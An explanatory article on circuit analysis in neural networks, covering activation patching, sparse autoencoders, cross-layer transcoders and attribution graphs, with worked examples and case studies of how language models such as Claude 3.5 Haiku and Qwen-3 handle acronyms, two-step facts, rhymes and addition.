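# Circuit analysis of neural networks: why it mostly explains single inputs, and mostly in language models

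## Circuits, features and interventions: the basic terms

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a neural network produces a given behaviour by finding the internal parts responsible and the connections between them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Engineers choose a network's layout and training data, but training sets its weights, often billions of numbers. Analysts can inspect every calculation the network performs, but they have no record of what the weights or calculations are for.

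The first sustained circuit analysis was done on image-recognition networks, where researchers worked out by hand how detectors of simple patterns combine into detectors of objects. Most of the work has since moved to language models, and the most detailed explanations now cover one model's answer to one prompt. The analyst decides at the start which parts of the network to treat as units and how many inputs to test them on, and these choices partly determine how far the explanation applies beyond that prompt.

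### Inside a transformer and a convolutional network

A language model receives text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and the token with the highest logit is the one the model rates most likely to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector and then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

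x (after the layer) = x (before) + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between token positions. One part of its weights determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them and how it writes the result to the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix to get the values of a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and uses a second matrix to turn the results into a vector that it adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all.

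The sum matters for circuit analysis because it lets distant layers interact directly. What a head in layer 2 adds is still there in layer 9 unless a later part cancels it. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights and call the product a virtual weight. It measures how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one added, and computing it requires no input text.

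A basic convolutional network, the older standard design for images, has no such running sum. Its layers consist of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern is present at each place in the image, and the network computes it by sliding a small block of weights across the channels of the layer below. A small grid of weights, perhaps three by three or five by five, connects any two channels in neighbouring layers, and an analyst can print this grid and look at it. Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, convert each patch into a vector, and then treat it much as a language model treats a token.

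### Circuits and the choice of unit

Either kind of network can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are parts of the computation and whose edges are the routes by which one part affects another. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a subset of the nodes and the edges between them, that produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this task, called indirect object identification, to 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

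That circuit's nodes are attention heads, which limits what an analyst can learn from it. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, but when they switched off every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The task therefore depends on something in those blocks that a graph of heads cannot show. A head's output at one position is also a vector that may carry several pieces of information, which a single node does not separate.

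Whether a model uses the same circuit for each prompt in a task can depend on the units chosen for the analysis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits from five language models on six tasks, once with heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the circuit was the top-scoring tenth of the units. The paper then measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. Under the same scoring method, the median share was 88.6 per cent with heads and blocks and 3.9 per cent with neurons. However, the head-and-block circuits were not specific to their tasks. Switching off one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as switching off the unrelated task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were task-specific.

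### Superposition and learned features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input, so neurons are not the natural unit of analysis. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to some property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

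Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set the idea out in a simple model. The activation vector h is a sum of feature directions w, each scaled by the value f of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading off one feature picks up some of the others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. For example, two features that are never negative can be stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, and the scheme fails only on the rare inputs where both are present. As the features become sparser, a decoder that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, whereas the best linear decoder never recovers more than half the variance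 of each. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a network has more features than dimensions, because features at right angles also look mixed if their directions do not line up with the neurons.

Analysts therefore have to find the useful units, if they exist. To look for them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on recorded activations. Its encoder expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the list at zero, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Researchers treat each entry as a candidate feature and look at the inputs that activate it to guess its meaning.

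An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not how the next MLP block transforms that state. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, again through a long list with few active entries. It can therefore replace the block, and an analyst can follow an effect through it from feature to feature. The cross-layer transcoder, a later version, has features that write to many layers.

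Even so, the learned features may not be the ones the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A feature can also match a verbal description well even if the network doesn't use it. Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that circuits built from features are no better than the others at being both repeatable across prompts and specific to a task.

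### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by intervening on it. One intervention, ablation, switches the part off. The simplest form sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never receive in normal use. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name plays which role but keeps the grammar.

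Ablation can mislead when a network has backup components. Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the score fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, normally idle in this task, took over the copying. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the test on the three main name movers, and the score rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Anyone relying on this test alone would conclude that the name movers are irrelevant, despite a good deal of other evidence that they matter.

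Activation patching asks a narrower question. It replaces an internal activation with the value which the same part had on another input. An example needs two prompts:

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On clean sentences of this type GPT-2 small averages 3.56, by Wang and colleagues' count. The corrupted sentence is the same exercise with the roles swapped, so its score should be about −3.56. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores the output of one head, then runs the corrupted prompt with the stored output put in place of the head's own. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction of the gap:

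(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the patch raises the score from −3.56 to −1.78. The fraction is then 0.25, so patching this head restores a quarter of the difference between the two prompts, although the model still answers "John". Repeating the procedure for all 144 heads shows which ones the information about the right name passes through.

A single head rarely produces a behaviour alone. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped head outputs at the last token in 2,048 pairs of such prompts and counted how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They needed to swap three heads to switch the answer in more than 90 per cent of prompt pairs; no one or two of the 144 heads were enough. Sweeps over one head at a time can also miss parts of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda's sweep, which used this kind of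 corrupted prompt, found only one of the three name movers.

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with two parts that feed a third. If the third part needs both inputs, restoring only one does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If the third part needs only one input, restoring either is enough, and corrupting one does no harm because the other is still there. The spare name movers are an example of this second case.

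The Alignment Forum post *how to think about activation patching* describes a problem specific to mirrored pairs of prompts. The score runs from −x to x, so a patch that only removes the wrong answer, without supplying the right one, brings the score to zero and gives a fraction of one half.

Patching detects only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds parts of the network that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It cannot find parts that register "the answer is a country", since that is true of both prompts. The results also hold only for the kind of prompt the experimenter used.

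### One input, one task, all inputs

A single-input circuit is one that an analyst finds for one prompt or image. It can show, for instance, which parts of a model made it write "Mary" in a particular sentence. An average over many sentences cannot show this, because a part that matters on average may have contributed nothing in that sentence. An attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to one output and by how much, also covers a single input.

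A task circuit identifies the parts a model generally relies on across many examples of a task. Wang and colleagues drew their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and found 26 heads that GPT-2 small generally uses to pick the indirect object. With every other head ablated, these heads reached 87 per cent of the full model's score. This claim covers only the task as they defined it. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, and the heads that normally steer attention away from "John" also attended to the repeated "Mary". Their analysis had not covered that pattern. Li and Subramani connect single-prompt circuits to task circuits by finding a circuit for each prompt and defining the task circuit as the units that appear in at least a chosen share of them.

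A global circuit describes how parts interact on every input, and researchers usually read it from the weights. Elhage and colleagues did this for very small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. They multiplied out a head's weights to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table shows which next tokens the head makes more likely if it attends to a given token, whatever the rest of the text. It covers every pair of tokens, including pairs that a collection of prompts would miss. It does not show what the head did on a particular input, because how much the head attends to each token depends on which other tokens are present.

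Papers often call the single-input scope "local", meaning near one input, as in calculus, rather than confined to a small region of the network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) holds the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps at the values they took on one fixed prompt, which makes the model behave as a linear function around that input. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the word the same way, describing attribution graphs as paths through a "local replacement model", a simplified copy of the network that researchers build separately for each prompt.

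## How one output is traced through a language model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a small 18-layer language model for research. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", this model continues with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model probably worked out the letters from the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses this prompt to explain how to build attribution graphs, and later work on such graphs largely follows its procedure. The paper also applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

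Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate the model's MLP blocks. They do this once per model, but they repeat all the later steps for each prompt.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

MLP blocks are the main obstacle to tracing an effect through a transformer. Their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. They are also nonlinear, so the effect of one input on a neuron depends on its other inputs. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces these neurons with sparse features, each of which belongs to one layer. Each feature has one encoder vector, which reads the residual stream at that layer, and one decoder vector for each MLP output from that layer onward.

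For layer ℓ, where the residual stream is x, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

The rows of W_enc are the encoder vectors, so the product gives one number per feature, its pre-activation. JumpReLU sets this number to zero if it falls below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The CLT's estimate ŷ of the MLP output y at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

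ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between ŷ and y, summed over layers. The sparsity loss, summed over all features i in all layers, is

λ · Σ tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i )

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants set by the experimenter. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so for strongly active features the loss approximately counts how many are on. Without the decoder length, training could lower the loss by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to compensate, while leaving the same features on.

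The research model has no MLP block in its first layer, which leaves 17 for the CLT to imitate. The CLT needs 17 encoder matrices and 153 decoder matrices (17 + 16 + … + 1), while ordinary per-layer transcoders would need 17 of each. The largest CLT for this model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the openly available 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

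The extra decoders are worthwhile because they shorten the graphs. In many transformers the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying early information or later additions will drown it out. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produce a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT puts all of them into features at layer 1. But if the original model does pass the information along step by step, the CLT's graph leaves those steps out.

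### From a replacement model to a local copy

An analyst can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, in which the CLT's estimates replace the original model's MLP outputs and attention works as usual. The replacement model accepts any prompt, but it only roughly approximates the original. An error at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so the CLT has to process activations unlike those it was trained on. The best replacement model for the 18-layer network predicts the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts.

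Explaining why the original model wrote "DAG" requires a replacement model that matches it more closely. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and use them to build a local replacement model.

To correct the CLT's mistakes, researchers subtract its estimate ŷ from the true MLP output y at every layer and token position, then add the difference back as a constant vector called the error term. Each corrected MLP output matches the original model's, so every layer receives the same input as in the original model and the logits are also the same. The error terms are correct only for the prompt used to compute them.

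The other recorded values are the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. An attention pattern is the set of weights, between 0 and 1, that a head gives to each earlier position. The head computes each weight by comparing the vectors at the current position and the earlier one, so the weights change when the vectors change. Normalisation divides the residual vector by a measure of its size before it enters a block, so the effect of any one feature depends on everything else in the stream. The local replacement model holds both the attention patterns and the denominators constant. Each head then applies a fixed linear transformation to the vector at each earlier position and copies a fixed fraction of the result, and normalisation divides by a fixed number.

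The result matches every activation and every logit of the original model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT has found the right mechanism. A CLT whose features never fired would also match perfectly, because the error terms would supply the MLP blocks' outputs.

This method can also use per-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use them to build local replacement models for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with the same error terms and freezing.

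### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt
- a feature node for each feature that is active at a given position
- an error node for each error term
- an output node for each likely next token

A feature gets one node for each position where it is active. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), creates output nodes for the most likely tokens, adding tokens until they cover 95 per cent of the probability or there are ten of them. In the running example, the output node of interest is the lowercase token "dag", because this model's vocabulary marks capital letters with a separate token.

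An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t and gives the direct effect of the one on the other:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. To find w, take the decoder vectors of s, follow them along every linear route to the place where t reads, and measure how well what arrives lines up with the encoder vector of t:

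w(s→t) = Σ W_dec(s→ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · W_enc(t)

The sum covers all layers ℓ from the source's layer up to, but not including, the target's. The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the change at t's position for each small change at the source's position in layer ℓ. It includes routes through the residual stream and frozen attention heads, but not routes through other features, which the graph shows as paths of several edges. Embedding and error nodes have no activation or decoder, so their own vectors replace a(s) times the decoder. For an output node, the target vector is the one that converts the final residual stream into that token's logit. Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, so the edge measures how much a source raises the token's logit relative to the average logit.

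The virtual weights in the previous section came from the model's weights alone. The same is true only of the part of w that runs straight along the residual stream, and even that part passes through the recorded normalisation. The rest passes through attention heads, so it depends on where they attended on this prompt.

To calculate the edges, the program picks a target node, places its encoder vector where the node reads its input, and runs a backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training. It treats attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs as constants, so the target's input depends linearly on earlier features. The gradient is therefore exact, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. One pass gives every edge into that target, and the program repeats the pass for each of the other targets. According to Hanna and colleagues,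 earlier researchers either switched off each active feature in turn, which takes one run of the model per feature, or used faster but less accurate gradient estimates. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion, although they traced back from at most the 7,500 most influential features.

The same linearity makes a feature's pre-activation h equal to the sum of its incoming edges:

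h(t) = Σ A(s→t)

Suppose that a target feature has four sources. One source feature has activation 2.0 and weight 0.8, another has activation 1.5 and weight −0.4, a token's embedding contributes 0.3 and an error node 0.2. Then

h = (2.0 × 0.8) + (1.5 × −0.4) + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5

The pre-activation of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 1.0, so the target feature is on, with an activation of 1.5. The first source feature was decisive, because without its contribution of 1.6 the pre-activation would be −0.1 and the target would be off. The pre-activation is linear in the sources, but the threshold makes the activation nonlinear. Transcoders with a bias, such as those for Qwen-3, also add a fixed number to the sum.

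### Influence

A full graph is too large to read. With around a hundred active features at each token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by an influence score that counts paths of every length to the output, not just direct edges, since a feature may matter only because it activates others.

They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that the shares into each node add up to one. In the example above, the absolute values total 2.7, and the shares are 0.59, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.07. The second feature, which lowered the target's activation, now counts as 22 per cent of the target's input. Influence therefore measures how much a node affects the output, but not whether its effect is positive or negative.

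Call the table of shares A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, because the strength of a path is the product of its shares. A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The edges never form a loop, so the powers of A become zero once they exceed the length of the longest path. The right-hand side gives the same total in a single calculation.

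Take a graph with one token, one feature, one error node and one output. The output takes 0.4 of its input directly from the token and 0.6 from the feature, and the feature takes 0.75 from the token and 0.25 from the error node. The influence on the output is then:

| Source | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
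| Error node | 0 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

The token's total influence is 0.85, more than double its direct share. The influences of the token and the error node add up to 1, since every path back from the output ends at one of them. The feature's 0.6 is already included in this sum, because the feature only passes on what it received. If a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on them, weighting each by its token's probability.

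### Pruning and the two scores

The program then uses these influence scores to prune the graph. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80 per cent of the total. It then recalculates influence for the smaller graph, scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98 per cent of the total score. These settings usually reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

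Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say that they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. The software package *circuit-tracer* has adopted the same defaults, whereas *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps 95 per cent of edge influence. The node threshold changes a graph considerably. On another acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group", it had the following effect:

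| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is one of two scores for how much of the graph the features account for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the table above, pruned nodes also count as error.

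In the small graph of the previous example, the output has weight 1 and takes nothing directly from an error node. The feature has weight 0.6, and 0.75 of its input comes from the token. Completeness is

(1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 1.45 / 1.6 ≈ 0.91

The other score, replacement, is the fraction of influence on the output that starts at the tokens rather than at error nodes. In this example it is 0.85, the total influence of the token.

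The replacement and completeness scores move further apart as paths get longer. Suppose the output takes all its input from one feature, that feature takes 0.8 from a second, the second takes 0.8 from a third, and the third takes 0.8 from a token, with error nodes supplying the remaining 0.2 each time. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. Completeness is 0.86, because it is based on each node's immediate inputs, so a step counts even if the path behind it leads to an error node. This helps explain why, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", per-layer transcoders scored close to the CLT on completeness (0.78 against 0.80) but far below it on replacement (0.37 against 0.61). Both scores describe the graph and do not test whether the original model works in the same way.

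### Reading the graph for "DAG"

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features are unlabelled. Ameisen and colleagues label a feature by looking at texts that activate it and at the tokens it makes more or less likely. They then merge features by hand into groups called supernodes. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different capitalisations and contexts. The researchers merge them because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later features. They tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

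Three main paths are left, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place in the acronym, such as a D at the start or an A in the middle. These letter features make "DAG" more likely, both directly and by activating a "say DAG" feature. The features for each word also have a direct edge to the output, which passes through attention heads but no other features. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N, also make "DAG" more likely.

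To test this reading, Ameisen and colleagues returned to the original model and reversed the sign of each group's activation while keeping the attention patterns at their recorded values. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing the group for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for writing "DA", as the graph predicts.

"National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model needs to know that the N has already been written. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend. If so, the graph could not show this effect, because it is built with the attention patterns held fixed.

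### Why the graph holds for one prompt

Frozen attention also limits what the graph can say about other prompts. The word "Digital" and the place where the model writes the acronym are at different positions, and only attention heads move information between positions. The edge from the "Digital" feature to the feature for an initial D therefore contains an attention weight. For a route through one head it can be written as

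edge = source activation × attention weight × fixed product

Ignoring normalisation, the fixed product depends only on the decoder vector, the head's copying weights and the encoder vector, so it is the same for every prompt. Suppose it is 0.8 and the "Digital" feature has an activation of 2.0. If the head attends to "Digital" with an attention weight of 0.9, the edge is 2.0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. On another prompt, where the head attends mostly to a different word and gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.1, the edge is 2.0 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first edge is nine times as strong as the second, although the two features and the model's weights are the same in both cases.

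This can change which nodes appear in the graph. Suppose the target feature's other inputs add up to 0.3 and its threshold is 1.0. Its pre-activation is then 1.74 on the first prompt and 0.46 on the second, so on the second prompt the feature is off and its node disappears, along with all the edges leading from it. Routes through several heads are even more sensitive because their attention weights are multiplied. Two heads in sequence with weights of 0.9 pass on 0.81 of the signal, while two with weights of 0.1 pass on 0.01.

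The recorded source activation, error terms and normalisation scale also vary between prompts. If the residual stream at the target's position is twice as large on another prompt, normalisation halves the edge's weight.

If the attention pattern were unfrozen, the edge would no longer have a single strength even on one prompt, so it still would not be a general fact about the model. Suppose a head attends to "Digital" with weight 0.5, which gives an edge of 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. In the local replacement model, doubling the feature's activation doubles the edge to 1.6. In the original model, a stronger "Digital" feature may also draw more attention to its own position. If the weight rises to 0.8, the contribution becomes 4.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, more than three times the starting value. A pre-activation is a sum of fixed contributions, one from each source, only while the attention patterns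 and normalisation denominators stay at their recorded values.

The method gets exact edges by giving up generality, and a better CLT would not change that. More accurate features would shrink the error terms, but attention would still differ from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal of circuit research as a graph whose units and connections are valid for all inputs, and they acknowledge that their own graphs fall short because they are valid only locally. The encoder and decoder vectors and the attention heads' copying weights stay the same across prompts, but the activations and attention weights that turn them into edges have to be measured again for each prompt.

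## Case studies of single outputs

A graph that holds for only one prompt can still show how the model handled that prompt, such as whether it worked out an intermediate fact or recalled the answer directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model.

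The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure that depends on what they found satisfying. The published cases are successes. The researchers call them existence proofs because each shows that a mechanism operates on at least one prompt, though not how often it operates. They chose prompts that looked interesting and set aside those whose graphs they couldn't make sense of, so mechanisms that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) captures well are probably over-represented.

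### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

The researchers labelled the graph's features and merged them into supernodes by hand, as in the "DAG" example. These groupings suit only this prompt. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas. That detail is irrelevant here but might matter for a question about Texan courts.

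In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score of "Austin", directly and through a "say Austin" group. "Dallas" features also have direct positive edges to "Austin" features, so Haiku appears to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

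Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with words that are not capitals.

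Swapping features gives better evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers traced the same question about Oakland, took the "California" features from that graph, and substituted them for the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut from Dallas alone had produced the original answer, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger injection to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit less well into this circuit.

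Changes in the model's output are more informative here than changes in other features. This is because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect the graph predicts before that layer appears automatically.

A medical prompt has a similar unwritten step. The researchers asked Haiku which one further symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes. Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, was not named in the prompt, but features for it were active and led to the answer. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a biliary disorder, the other diagnosis represented in the graph. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the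 model suggested checking for chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared possible diagnoses.

### Planning a rhyme

Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active there before the model had written any of the second line, activated by features for the sound of "it". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, reaching the end of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

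The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to wording that led towards "habit".

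To test whether this extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. A poem that begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light" normally continues "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, the line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". These injections show that such features can steer a line, but not how often the model uses them without injection. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model had not planned or the CLT lacked the relevant features.

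Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in openly available models and gave planning a stricter definition with two conditions:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at a later position, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Under this definition, being able to predict a model's future words is not enough to show planning. A model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable but does not plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be present at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. This case would still fail the second condition, because the model would write "is" after "Texas" regardless of which city was the capital.

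The study covers five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" on more than 80 per cent of the examples that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the largest model's graph, "accountant" features activate features for writing "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on failed examples made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These two models seem to have the mechanism but not to activate it reliably. The interventions had almost no effect where the right article was "a", the more common one.

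The results for rhyming couplets differed from those for Haiku. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Its graphs mostly contained features for the sound of the rhyme, not for a particular word. Towards the end of the second line, the model attended to the end of the first line and took the sound from there. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning.

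To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under this intervention, then had the steered model finish each. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the altered line had not prepared for the new rhyme any better than the original. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". Planning a whole line around its last word, as Haiku did with "rabbit", may need a larger model. The two studies also used different kinds of transcoder, which could have affected which planning features they found.

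### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has two parallel paths. In the path for approximate size, features for adding something near 57 lead to features for adding roughly 36 and 60, which lead to "the sum is near 92". In the path for the last digit, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the answer. Lindsey and colleagues labelled these features from their activity on 10,000 addition problems, rather than on this prompt alone.

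The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires just before the end time of a period that began at minute 6, lasted 38 or 39 minutes and ended at minute 45. It also fires in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

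In this case, a feature found on one prompt does the same job on a very different one. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unexplained. The feature's effect also depends on context. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 plus 5 push the model towards writing 9, but they also supply the 9 to a later multiplication step. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, steer the model towards the multiplication, and it correctly writes 27.

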